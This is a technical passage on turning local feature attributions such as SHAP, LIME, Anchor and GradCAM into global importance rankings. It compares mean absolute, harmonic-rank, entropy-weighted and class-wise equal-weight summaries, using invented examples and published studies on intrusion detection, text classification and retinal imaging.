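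They found the mean absolute attribution "inappropriate" for features that are rarely active, meaning that the two responses seldom differ in them. So they added the harmonic mean rank:

$$\left(\frac{1}{|V_j|}\sum_{i \in V_j} \frac{1}{r_{ij}}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $V_j$ is the set of samples in which feature $j$ is active, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $|\phi_{ij}|$ within row $i$, with 1 for the largest. The harmonic mean gives a lot of weight to occasional first places. A feature that ranks first in half of its samples and tenth in the other half has a harmonic mean rank of 1.8, although its ordinary average rank is 5.5.

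In the invented dataset, A, C and D all score about 1 and B scores 1.05, because C outranks B in ten samples. The measure gives common features no advantage, so a typing error ties with the feature behind 99% of the predictions.

The mean absolute attribution and the harmonic mean rank give nearly the same published results for groups of features. Verhoeven and colleagues sorted the features of PRISM, one of their two preference datasets, into twelve blocks and ranked the blocks for three outcomes: performance on pairs seen in training, performance on unseen pairs, and the difference. Apart from ties, the two measures put the blocks in the same order for two outcomes and swap one pair of neighbouring blocks for the third. The block that flags non-English text, personal information and policy violations comes last or joint last every time, although Verhoeven and colleagues state that such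 cases are rare but have large effects. Such low ranks would be odd if they came only from flagged pairs, so the block-level ranks probably include unflagged pairs too.

Tree-based models make it easiest to decide whether a feature is active, because a feature that is not on a sample's path through the trees gets an attribution of exactly zero. *RoSHAP* (2026) models these zeros separately from the sizes of the nonzero attributions. It also refits the model on many resampled versions of the training data to estimate how much each feature's attributions vary. This could help catch a feature like D. A standard resample, drawn with replacement, omits any given sample about 37% of the time, and a model trained without the typing error would probably not use D at all.

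### Showing developers four rankings

Okeson and colleagues also tested whether extra rankings help people. They first interviewed ten developers, all of whom used mean absolute rankings and had one to seven years of machine learning experience. Seven returned for a second interview of about an hour. Three who regularly worked with medical data got the mortality model, and the other four got the income model.

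Each developer first explored a notebook with the usual bar chart, a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for every feature. A second notebook added bar charts for the range, the percentile range and the top-three frequency. With each notebook, the interviewer asked what the model had learned, how the developer would explain this to someone outside machine learning, and what they would do next to debug the model.

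Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed from chart to chart. One had listed capital gain as influential after the first notebook, but then noticed that it ranked lower by top-three frequency and concluded that outliers had pulled up its mean. Another investigated diastolic blood pressure because of its top-three frequency and found a group of patients with readings below 20. Such readings are hardly realistic, so the values were probably missing or mistyped.

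Three developers looked for agreement between the charts. Two of them also looked for disagreement, and described merging the charts back into one list of features that ranked high on all of them. Serramazza and colleagues automate something similar by keeping only the features that remain after two cuts. This is a sensible way to find features that matter by almost any definition, but it discards the rare features that the extra rankings were supposed to reveal.

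The developers were less certain after using the second notebook. With the first, most had based their answers on a few top features, typically three to five. With the second, one was "not sure which one to trust" and another said that it had "broadened my confidence intervals". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because they think developers trust the usual ranking too much. The beeswarm plots had shown the spread of every feature's attributions from the start, but this had not made the developers cautious.

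It is less clear whether the developers understood the models better, because the study did not measure whether their second answers were more accurate than their first. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so some answers might have changed on a second look at the same model even without new charts.

The developers' most common worry was time. One said that people in industry are often short of it and could easily skip the extra charts. The developers were using the charts for the first time and for less than an hour, so practice might make the comparison faster. But both datasets have few features, and comparing four rankings of several thousand features would presumably take longer.

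### Three scores for words

Text is an extreme case of rarely active features, because most words are absent from most documents. Van der Linden and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a word from its LIME attributions and explained what each one assumes.

LIME's own global score, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is the square root of the summed sizes:

$$L_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_{ij}|}$$

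It assumes that a larger attribution means a larger effect, even when the attributions come from different documents. It also assumes that words that occur more often have more effect on the model. (The version that Ahern and colleagues used, with squared attributions, ranks words by their mean square instead.)

The per-occurrence average is $m_j$, the average size where present, from the earlier decomposition. It is the sum of the sizes divided by $N_j$, the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero attribution. It drops the assumption about frequency but assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word matters a lot for one class and also appears in documents of other classes, those other documents pull its average down.

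The entropy-weighted score favours words whose importance is concentrated in few classes. Let $S_c$ be the documents that the model assigns to class $c$. Each word's importance is first split into shares across the classes, and the entropy $H_j$ measures how evenly these shares are spread:

$$h_{jc} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_c} |\phi_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_{c'}} |\phi_{ij}|}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c h_{jc} \log h_{jc}$$

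LIME's score then gets a weight between 0 and 1:

$$L^H_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) L_j$$

$H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. The weight is 1 for a word with all its importance in one class and 0 for the most evenly spread word. This weighting assumes that an important word is one that distinguishes between classes. Entropy alone would not be enough, because a word that occurs only once always has the lowest possible entropy.

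An invented example shows how the scores differ. In a collection with 20 equally common topics, "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 10,000 documents, spread evenly over the topics. "Puck" has 0.4 in each of 50 documents, all about hockey. "Pitch" has 0.5 in each of ten baseball documents and 0.02 in each of 95 others, five from each remaining topic. A misspelt word has 0.6 in one document.

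| Word | Sum of sizes | LIME's score | Per-occurrence average | Entropy weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| puck | 20 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 4.5 |
| pitch | 6.9 | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| misspelt word | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.8 |

LIME's score ranks "the" first, and the per-occurrence average ranks the misspelling first. Only the entropy-weighted score ranks "puck" first, but it penalises "pitch" surprisingly heavily. Baseball accounts for 72% of that word's total, but its share $h_{jc}$ is only 27% because taking square roots before computing the shares inflates the 19 smaller shares.

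Entropy weighting would not have moved B or C up the ranking in the invented dataset. Each feature there matters in only one class, so A, B and C all get a weight of 1 and stay in the same order. It could also do harm when the features are not words. The earlier fraud feature, which separates fraudulent from honest payments perfectly, would get a weight of 0 if the classes were equally large, because it is equally important in both.

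### Testing a ranking by removing words

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the scores with the word-removal test mentioned earlier. They call it AOPC-global and adapted it from a test for local explanations, the area over the perturbation curve. Each document loses the words that rank highest in the global list among those it contains. Let $x_i^{(k)}$ be document $i$ after losing $k$ words, and let $f$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

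$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[f(x_i) - f(x_i^{(k)})\right]$$

If a document's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after one removal and to 0.6 after two, the drops are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and their average is 0.17. A higher average means a better ranking. If the drop grows steeply over the first few removals, the words at the top of the list have a strong effect.

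The sentiment data were 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, half positive and half negative. A recurrent network classified 85% of them correctly. The other dataset, 20 Newsgroups, has about 20,000 posts on 20 topics, and a convolutional network classified about 75% of them correctly. Van der Linden and colleagues removed up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post.

LIME's own score barely beat random removal. The curves for the other two scores rose steeply from the first word. The per-occurrence average was slightly ahead on sentiment, and entropy weighting was ahead by a larger margin on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the number of classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each explanation covers both, but with 20 classes an explanation covers only the predicted one. A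 word that is decisive for hockey may get small attributions in posts on other topics, and these lower its per-occurrence average.

Both datasets have classes of nearly equal size, so they don't test entropy weighting under class imbalance. The formula gives some reason for concern, because the shares come from sums and larger classes have larger sums. If a word has the same average effect in a 99% class and a 1% class, its shares are 0.91 and 0.09. In a two-class problem where the entropies span the full range, its weight is 0.56, as if the word were fairly specific to the majority class.

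A later experiment supports dividing by occurrences. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) applies AOPC-global to a classifier that predicts from a biomedical abstract whether the paper will be highly cited. With up to ten words removed, AOPC-global was 0.48 for the per-occurrence average of LIME attributions, 0.26 for LIME's own score, 0.33 for an aggregate of absolute SHAP values, and 0 for random removal. A method designed for this type of classifier did best, at 0.50. It scores each word by running the model on a document that contains only that word.

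The two LIME results give the cleanest comparison because they summarise the same kind of attribution. The SHAP result differs in both attribution method and summary. LIME's own score did much better than random here. One possible reason is that each LIME explanation covered only 15 words, which would leave many common words with no attribution in most abstracts.

### Noise on frequent words

Summing the absolute values of attributions can rank common words high even if the model doesn't use them. Suppose the attributions of "the" are pure noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 documents, their signed sum would usually be between -2 and 2, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The absolute values average about 0.008 and can't cancel, so they would add up to about 80, four times the total for "puck" in the table above.

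*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) addresses this problem for Anchor, a method that gives yes-or-no answers instead of scores. To test a word in a document, Anchor keeps that word and randomly replaces others with words that a language model suggests. If the classifier's decision stays the same in a large enough share of the altered documents, the word is an anchor. The test relies on random samples, so it is sometimes wrong, and a word that occurs 50,000 times has 50,000 chances to pass by accident.

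With Anchor, LIME's score becomes the square root of the number of times a word is an anchor, and the per-occurrence average becomes the share of the word's occurrences in which it is an anchor. Mor and colleagues object that counting favours function words, and that the share reaches its maximum of 100% for a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor.

Their alternative is a simple probabilistic model, fitted separately for each class. A fraction $\alpha$ of anchors are genuine and come from a distribution $t$ over words. The rest are mistakes and come from the same distribution as non-anchors. If $a_w$ is word $w$'s share of all anchors and $b_w$ is its share of all non-anchors, then $a_w = \alpha t_w + (1-\alpha) b_w$. Solving for $t_w$ gives the score:

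$$t_w = \frac{a_w}{\alpha} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b_w$$

This can come out negative, so they add a smoothing step that turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. In their experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, which makes the score $2a_w - b_w$. Here it is for three invented words in a collection with 10,000 anchors and 1,000,000 non-anchors:

| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | Share of occurrences | $2a_w - b_w$ |
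|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 300 | 0.6% | 0.010 |
| disappointed | 280 | 200 | 71% | 0.040 |
| misspelt word | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.0002 |

Counting anchors puts "the" first and the share of occurrences puts the misspelling first. The new score puts "disappointed" well ahead of both.

The correction is only partial. The score can be written as $a_w + (1/\alpha - 1)(a_w - b_w)$, so a word with equal shares of anchors and non-anchors keeps its full anchor share. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a common word falls to zero only if its share of anchors is half its share of non-anchors. This may be why the top ten words for one class of toy reviews still include "not", "but" and "it", next to "disappointment", "broke" and "waste". The effect is much larger in a set of tweets about the coronavirus, where "corona" drops from fifteenth for the positive class by LIME's score to below 750th.

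Running Anchor on every word of every document is slow. A direct run on 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days, and it still took more than an hour after they optimised the code. They then sped up the calculation by as much as 30 times, partly by requiring less certainty about each anchor. In most of their experiments this did not hurt the final list of words, and it sometimes improved it, so an aggregate can tolerate a fair amount of error in single explanations as long as the errors are random.

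Errors may not be random, though. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares attribution methods on artificial sentences and finds that the methods differ in which words and positions they most often rank first. Averaging over more documents would not remove such a preference.

Counting how often each word ranks among the top attributions does not solve the problem either. *DocXEval* (2026) reports how often each word falls in the top 1% for LayoutLMv3, a model that classifies and reads documents using both their text and their layout. Common function words dominate on all five datasets. Some of the other frequent words make sense, such as "total" and "subtotal" on receipts, while specific numbers such as "50,000" may reflect a bias from the training data. We can't tell from these counts whether the model relies on function words or whether they often reach the top 1% because they appear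 so often in the documents.

### Why removal tests disagree

Mor and colleagues evaluated the scores on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews, using a different removal test. They removed only the 20 highest-ranked words for a class, wherever they occurred, so documents that contained none of them stayed unchanged. The per-occurrence average, which had done well for van der Linden and colleagues, did worst. The new score had the steepest initial drop, but LIME's score and entropy weighting did about as well overall. The last two scores were almost the same here because most words were anchors for at most one class and so had low entropy.

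The results are compatible because the tests give prevalence different weight. If each of the top 20 words occurs in five of 10,000 documents, removing them all changes at most 100 documents, so the average probability can't fall by more than one percentage point. Removing one word from a whole collection lowers the average probability by the word's prevalence times its average effect where it occurs, which is the same kind of product as the mean absolute attribution. AOPC-global removes the same number of words from every document, so prevalence matters much less. Each test therefore favours the kind of summary it resembles. The test by Mor and colleagues suits someone who wants the 20 words that account for most of the model's behaviour, while AOPC-global suits someone who wants to know which words matter most in the documents that contain them.

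*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a related problem with features of a language model's internal activity. The features with the highest global scores are often inactive in a given sentence, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Partly for this reason, which is unrelated to the ranking's quality, a global ranking predicts the effect of removing features in a single sentence worse than a local ranking does. AOPC-global avoids this problem because it removes only words that a document contains.

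Mor and colleagues argue that their word lists are more useful than the removal test shows. For the same toy reviews, the per-occurrence average picks words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "files". They also wrote short sentences around their own top words and added each sentence to every document of the opposite class. Adding "People should support others more" to tweets cut the classifier's accuracy by 62%, compared with 1% when "back" replaced "support". This is convincing evidence that the classifier is very sensitive to these words. They did not test the top words from the other scores this way, so the experiment is weaker evidence that their score is better at finding such words.

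*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) combines explanations from a detector of machine-written text both over all utterances together and separately for each dialogue act, which is the function of an utterance, such as asking a question. It does this with two formulas, the aggregation by Mor and colleagues and a measure of which words are unusually common in one set of texts compared with another. In every setting and with both formulas, removing words according to the separate rankings affected the detector's predictions more than removing them according to the overall ranking.

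## Averaging within each class and weighting classes equally

If every sample has a class label, an analyst can deal with imbalance directly instead of searching for a better exponent or threshold. Split the rows of the attribution matrix by class, compute the class-wise averages $I_{jc}$ from earlier, and report them side by side, together with the class sizes. If the audience needs a single ranking, take the unweighted mean over the $M$ classes, which is the equal-weight average:

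$$I_j^{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c} I_{jc}$$

Here are both for the invented dataset with 9,900 majority and 100 minority samples:

| Feature | Majority mean | Minority mean | Overall mean | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

B's overall mean was a twenty-fifth of A's, but its equal-weight mean is four times A's. With two classes weighted equally, a minority feature outranks a majority feature whenever its average within its own class is larger. Under the overall mean, that average had to be more than 99 times as large.

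C is still third because only ten of the 100 minority samples use it, so its attribution of 3.0 averages to 0.3 over the class. A feature can be rare within its own class, which is a reason to average by family as well. But C now ranks above the ten weak majority features from earlier, whose equal-weight means are only 0.015.

The separate columns are more informative than the single ranking, because an equal-weight mean of 0.25 could come from 0.5 in one class and 0 in the other, as it does for A, or from 0.25 in both.

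### Micro- and macro-averaged accuracy

People who evaluate classifiers already make the same choice. Micro-averaged accuracy counts every sample equally, so it equals overall accuracy. Macro-averaged accuracy, also called balanced accuracy, is the unweighted mean of the per-class accuracies.

Sutradhar and Venkatesh (2026), in *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD*, report results for a baseline model that sorts 29,704 network connections into normal traffic and four kinds of attack. The rarest class has only 50 connections. These are user-to-root attacks, in which an intruder tries to gain administrator rights, and the model finds 45 of them. Its overall accuracy is 97.9% and its macro-averaged accuracy is 96.3%. If it missed all 50, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, because these attacks make up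 0.17% of the connections. Macro-averaged accuracy would fall by 18 points, to about 78%, because each of the five classes has a weight of 20%.

Accuracy can be much higher than balanced accuracy. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.61 for a two-class model with a rare positive class. A model that ignores its features has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

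### Which output and which samples

"Per class" can mean two different things when applied to attributions. A classifier with several classes has a separate score for each, so each score has its own attribution matrix. The analyst chooses both an output class $k$, whose score to explain, and a sample class $c$, whose samples to average:

$$I_j^{(k,c)} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} \bigl|\phi_{ij}^{(k)}\bigr|$$

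The usual multi-class bar chart has one coloured segment per output. The segment for output $k$ has length $\sum_c \pi_c I_j^{(k,c)}$, so the chart shows the outputs separately but still pools samples from all classes.

Suppose the score in the invented dataset is the log-odds of the minority class. Then the chart for the minority output shows the overall means of 0.495, 0.02 and 0.003. A has by far the largest mean, although it has no effect on any minority sample. The chart for the majority output is identical, because the majority's log-odds are the minority's with the sign reversed. In any two-class model whose scores are log-odds or probabilities, a chart split by output has two identical halves.

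Recent papers often present charts of this kind. *Automated and Explainable Denial of Service Analysis for AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) splits each feature's contribution across six output labels. *Toward Postural State Classification in Immersive VR with Multimodal Data* (2026) has one chart for balanced posture and one for imbalanced posture, but describes the bars in both as averages across all samples. *Explainable Threat Attribution for IoT Networks Using Conditional SHAP* (2026) plots "the mean SHAP values across all instances", grouped by class, which could mean either kind of split. *Detecting Cybersecurity Threats by Integrating Explainable AI with SHAP Interpretability* (2026) uses bars for the overall mean and coloured dots for the effects in each class.

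A caption should name both the class whose score is explained and the class whose samples are averaged, for example "attributions to the botnet score, averaged over botnet samples". Using the same class for both is the natural default, since it shows which features make the model recognise that class. Other combinations are also useful. For example, attributions to the botnet score averaged over normal traffic show which features keep normal traffic from being flagged as botnet traffic.

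### True labels, predicted labels and true positives

The analyst also has to decide which samples belong to a class. The baseline model of Sutradhar and Venkatesh has a precision of 30.6% for user-to-root attacks, so it must have flagged about 147 connections to find its 45. This gives three quite different groups:

| Group | Connections | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 50 (45 found, 5 missed) | how the model treats real attacks |
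| Predicted label | 147 (45 real, 102 false alarms) | what the model reacts to when it raises this alarm |
| True positives | 45 | what the model reacts to when it is right |

Grouping by predicted label needs no true labels, so it also works on new data. But here more than two thirds of the "attack" average would come from connections that were not user-to-root attacks. An average over true positives gives the clearest picture but leaves out every error. *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (2026) reports that mean delay, average hop count and mean jitter have more weight in misclassified cases than overall. Someone who looked only at true positives could easily miss these features.

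*X-MAP* (2026), a method for analysing errors in spam and phishing detection, splits the attributions instead of the messages. Positive attributions count as support for spam or phishing and negative ones as support for a legitimate message, so one message can contribute to both rankings. *X-MAP* ranks features by how often they support a class and how much they contribute when they do, with a small minimum frequency to keep rare features from dominating. A minimum of 1% would also remove a feature like C if applied to the whole dataset, where its prevalence is 0.1%, but not if applied within the minority class, where it is 10%.

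### The selection effect

Grouping by predicted label has a less obvious problem. SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so for any group $G$ of samples

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

If the analyst picks samples because their score is above some threshold $t$, their attributions must add up to more than $t - \mathbb{E}[f]$ on average, even if the model has learned nothing useful. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) states the same sum rule, called completeness, for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the sample.

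This example uses a model trained on pure noise. Each sample has ten features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and fair coin tosses determine both the features and the label. The trained model is $f = 0.5 + 0.05\sum_j x_j$, so the SHAP value of each feature is $0.05\,x_j$. Samples with a score of at least 0.8 have eight or more positive features, and their average score is 0.82. Every feature has a signed mean of about +0.03 in this group, so all ten appear to be evidence for the positive class.

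Grouping by true label avoids this mistake. Because the labels have nothing to do with the features, every signed mean is zero in both classes, apart from chance variation. A difference between the signed means of the true classes is some evidence that a feature helps the model separate them, while a difference between the predicted classes is partly guaranteed by the grouping itself.

Mean absolute attributions show neither pattern in this example because every entry has size 0.05. In general, however, the selection effect also influences them. Their sum is at least as large as the sum of the signed means, and selecting high scores raises this lower bound.

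### Heat maps for three retinal diseases

*Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu, 2021) contains the clearest use of equal class weights. Averaging explanations pixel by pixel normally makes no sense for images, because a given pixel may show an ear in one photograph and the sky in another. But in wide-angle photographs of the retina, each pixel shows roughly the same part of the eye once the right eyes are mirrored, so each pixel can serve as a feature.

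Engelmann and colleagues used 4,894 images of healthy eyes, 3,261 with diabetic retinopathy, 2,440 with glaucoma and 933 with retinal detachment, all from a Japanese hospital. They split the data into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. Their model, a standard ResNet18 image network, gives a separate probability for each disease because one eye can have several. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it. The test AUC was 0.9835 for retinal detachment, 0.9313 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.9180 for glaucoma.

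For the local explanations they used GradCAM, which produces a heat map $E_i^l$ of the regions of image $i$ that supported label $l$. The map for a disease is an average over the $n_l$ images that have it, weighted by the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i(l)$:

$$E^l = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \hat{p}_i(l)\,E_i^l, \qquad E^{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} E^l$$

They call these images "true positives", but the formula includes every image with the label, with no cut-off for the prediction. They leave out images without the disease because their heat maps for it are mostly noise and, for a rare disease, would outweigh the rest in the average. The probability weights reduce the influence of noisy maps from images where the model was unsure.

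The overall map is an unweighted mean over diseases, chosen "to preserve information about all labels even if the data is imbalanced". Weighting each disease by its number of images would have given retinal detachment 14% of the total instead of a third. The weights are still not perfectly equal, because the formula divides by the number of images and not by the sum of the probabilities, so a disease that the model predicts less confidently gets a fainter map. If two diseases had average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and otherwise similar heat maps, they would influence the overall map in a ratio of three to two.

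The maps mostly match what doctors know. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its map is concentrated around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The map for diabetic retinopathy also centres on the disc but spreads further over the retina. The map for retinal detachment highlights the upper outer quadrant, where detachments are most common. Unexpectedly, the glaucoma map also has some weight at the left and right edges of the retina, and the detachment map has some in a corner of the image that doesn't show the retina.

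To test the overall map, Engelmann and colleagues proposed Progressive Erasing Plus Progressive Restoration (PEPPR). It replaces the least important 5% of pixels with random noise, then the least important 10%, and so on until none are left, measuring the AUC for each disease at every step without retraining. It then starts from a blank image and restores pixels, again beginning with the least important. This second pass is meant to detect duplicated information. Erasing alone can't show whether a region is unnecessary because the model doesn't use it or because another region contains the same information.

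Erasing half the image barely changed the AUC for any of the three diseases. For glaucoma, the most important 5% of the image was enough for an AUC above 0.8, and restoring that 5% at the end of the second pass raised the AUC sharply. The AUCs also rose almost steadily throughout the second pass, so the outer regions contain usable information. The least important 5% alone gave AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7, although those pixels show no retina. This could indicate an artefact in the data, though the model still works well after those pixels are erased.

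This is good evidence that the equal-weight map identifies regions that matter to the model. The study did not test a pooled map for comparison, so it does not show that equal weights are better than weights by class size.

A follow-up with seven diseases shows why it helps to score each label separately, since a single average would have hidden a difference between them. In *Detection of multiple retinal diseases in ultra-widefield fundus images using deep learning*, Engelmann, McTrusty and colleagues (2022) could erase 90% of the image without a significant drop in AUC. Restoring the last 10%, around the centre of the retina, raised the AUC by more than about 0.1 for four diseases that mainly affect the optic disc or the centre of vision. It added less than about 0.03 for the other three, which cause more damage in the periphery.

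### Explaining accuracy or loss

Attributions to a model's score measure how much each feature moves the score, whether or not it moves it toward the correct answer. An alternative is to attribute the model's performance on each sample to the features, then average those attributions with their signs kept.

One version, discussed earlier with *Asymmetric Shapley values*, explains the probability the model gives to each sample's true class. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting averages global Shapley values. They divide up the accuracy expected if labels are drawn from the model's probabilities. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) points out that this expected accuracy reflects the model's confidence as well as its correctness. Ordinary accuracy treats a correct prediction made with probability 0.51 the same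 as one made with 0.99.

Averaging only over the samples of class $c$ gives the signed means $\bar\phi_{jc}$, with the sum

$$\sum_j \bar{\phi}_{jc} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_c(x) \mid y = c\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_c(x')\bigr]$$

This is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ on samples of that class, minus the average it gives to class $c$ on all samples. Now take the unweighted mean over the $M$ classes. The model's probabilities for any sample add up to 1, so the subtracted terms, or offsets, average to exactly $1/M$:

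$$\sum_j \bar{\phi}_j^{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_c \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_c(x) \mid y = c\bigr] - \frac{1}{M}$$

The first term on the right is a balanced version of expected accuracy, and the second is what guessing would achieve. With equal class weights, the total therefore resembles balanced accuracy rather than accuracy, and the offset no longer depends on the class sizes.

Another version explains the loss, the penalty that a model pays for a wrong prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call it SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). Let $f_S$ be the model's expected prediction given only the features in $S$, so that $f_\varnothing$ is its average prediction, and let $\ell$ be the loss. SAGE values are the Shapley values of

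$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

SAGE values add up to the total reduction in loss from using all the features instead of always giving the average prediction. Covert and colleagues show that a feature's SAGE value is also the average, over all samples, of its SHAP value for the loss on each sample. It can therefore be split by class.

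We can compare the two versions using the earlier model that always gives probability 0.9 to the true class, on data with a 1% minority class. The loss is cross-entropy, which is $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true class.

| Total over all features | Minority | Majority | Weighted by class size | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gained | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.400 |
| Loss removed | 2.120 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 1.065 |

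Even when the weights follow class size, the minority class contributes half of the 0.016 and 71% of the 0.030, despite being 1% of the data. This is because the average prediction is already nearly right for majority samples, so the features can improve it only slightly there. In contrast, the mean absolute attribution of a score counts every change in a majority sample's score in full.

With equal weights, the minority class supplies 99% or more of both totals, so the equal-weight ranking is practically the minority's ranking. Reporting the two classes separately makes more sense here than averaging them. The starting point of 0.892 for the majority and 0.108 for the minority comes from imbalanced reference data, which the analyst could change.

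Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE's totals directly by sampling, which took between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer model evaluations than explaining every sample and averaging. An analyst can get a class-wise version by running the same algorithm on the samples of one class while keeping the reference data fixed.

Both methods depend on how they fill in unknown features. The standard way is to copy values from unrelated samples, which can create impossible combinations. Frye and colleagues trained a network to tell young abalone from old ones using their weights and lengths, which are highly correlated. The standard method gave one feature a large negative global Shapley value, which makes no sense as a share of the model's accuracy. They avoid this by drawing values that are realistic given the known features. But then a feature the model never uses can get credit because it is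 correlated with one the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for this, while Covert and colleagues consider it desirable in some cases.

### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Weighting the classes equally gives a single ranking for a population in which half of all payments are fraudulent, and no bank has payments like that. The class-wise averages avoid this problem because they need no assumption about how common each class is. Anyone who knows the expected mix of classes can combine the averages, weighting them by that mix.

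Other weights may also be reasonable, such as ones based on how serious an error is in each class. If the minority has weight $w$ and the majority $1-w$, then in the invented dataset B outranks A when $2.0\,w > 0.5\,(1-w)$, or $w > 0.2$. C outranks A only when $w > 0.625$. B therefore ranks above A for most values of $w$, whereas the order of A and C depends on how much the analyst cares about the minority.

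A more serious problem is that equal weighting depends on how the classes are defined. The five classes in the intrusion data are normal traffic and four kinds of attack, so attacks have 80% of the total weight. Merging the attacks into one class would reduce that to 50%, even though the connections and the original model's predictions would stay the same. A ranking that changes a lot under such a merger should be reported together with the class-wise averages used to compute it.

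### Noise in the rare class

The minority mean is less certain because it averages 100 samples rather than 9,900. If attributions vary equally in both classes, its standard error is about ten times larger, yet it gets half the weight in the equal-weight average. A single error in a minority sample also has more effect. If the misplaced decimal point behind feature D is in a minority sample, D's mean attribution is 0.0004 over all samples, 0.04 within the minority class, and 0.02 with equal class weights.

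The retinal maps show the same problem. In the study with seven diseases, macular hole had the fewest images and the noisiest map. Engelmann and colleagues attribute the noise partly to the small number of images and partly to the model's poor performance on the disease, with an AUC of only 0.80. Small groups can also produce misleading averages that more precise estimates would not fix. When *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* computed mean absolute SHAP values separately for eight age groups, a feature for having ever been married had implausibly large values in some of them. The paper attributes these values to data imbalance and the nearly perfect correlation between age and marital status in those groups.

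Pooling doesn't solve this problem. The overall mean is more precise because it mostly measures the majority, but it is just as uncertain about the minority. It is better to show the class-wise average with its sample size and say that it is uncertain.

A class-wise average can also be precise and still describe few of the samples in the class. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compared SHAP with a logic-based method that looks for minimal sets of feature values sufficient to justify a prediction. On three datasets, SHAP explanations were less consistent across alerts for the same type of attack.

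### When class-wise averaging changes little

For two classes, the difference between the equal-weight and overall means is

$$I_j^{\text{eq}} - I_j = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)\bigl(I_{j,\text{min}} - I_{j,\text{maj}}\bigr)$$

The difference between averaging over all examples and weighting the classes equally is small if the classes are nearly equal in size, or if the feature's attributions have about the same average size in both classes. If those average sizes are exactly the same, the two methods give the same result, even when the classes are extremely imbalanced.

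Few studies directly compare class-specific and pooled rankings on real imbalanced data, and the recent intrusion-detection papers mostly show class-specific charts without making that comparison. The closest test is an older paper, *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2022), which predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from 21 continuous variables, such as age and blood pressure. About 8.8% of the patients died.

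The researchers averaged SHAP values once over all 8,982 validation patients and once over 1,579 patients, about half of whom had died, using the same balanced reference data both times. The second average is close to one that weights the two classes equally, but not identical, because they first grouped the survivors into three clusters and drew equally from each, which also changes the average among survivors. Using fewer patients cut the running time from 17 minutes to under 4, but an analyst who has already computed all the attributions can reweight them without discarding any.

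Eleven of the 21 variables changed rank. To test whether the new ranking was better, Liu and colleagues trained models on the top 3 variables, the top 4, and so on up to 20. Both rankings gave nearly the same AUC. It was 0.747 for the top 3 with either ranking, and the largest difference was 0.005, for the top 7 (0.795 against 0.800). Most of the improvement they report came from balancing the reference data.

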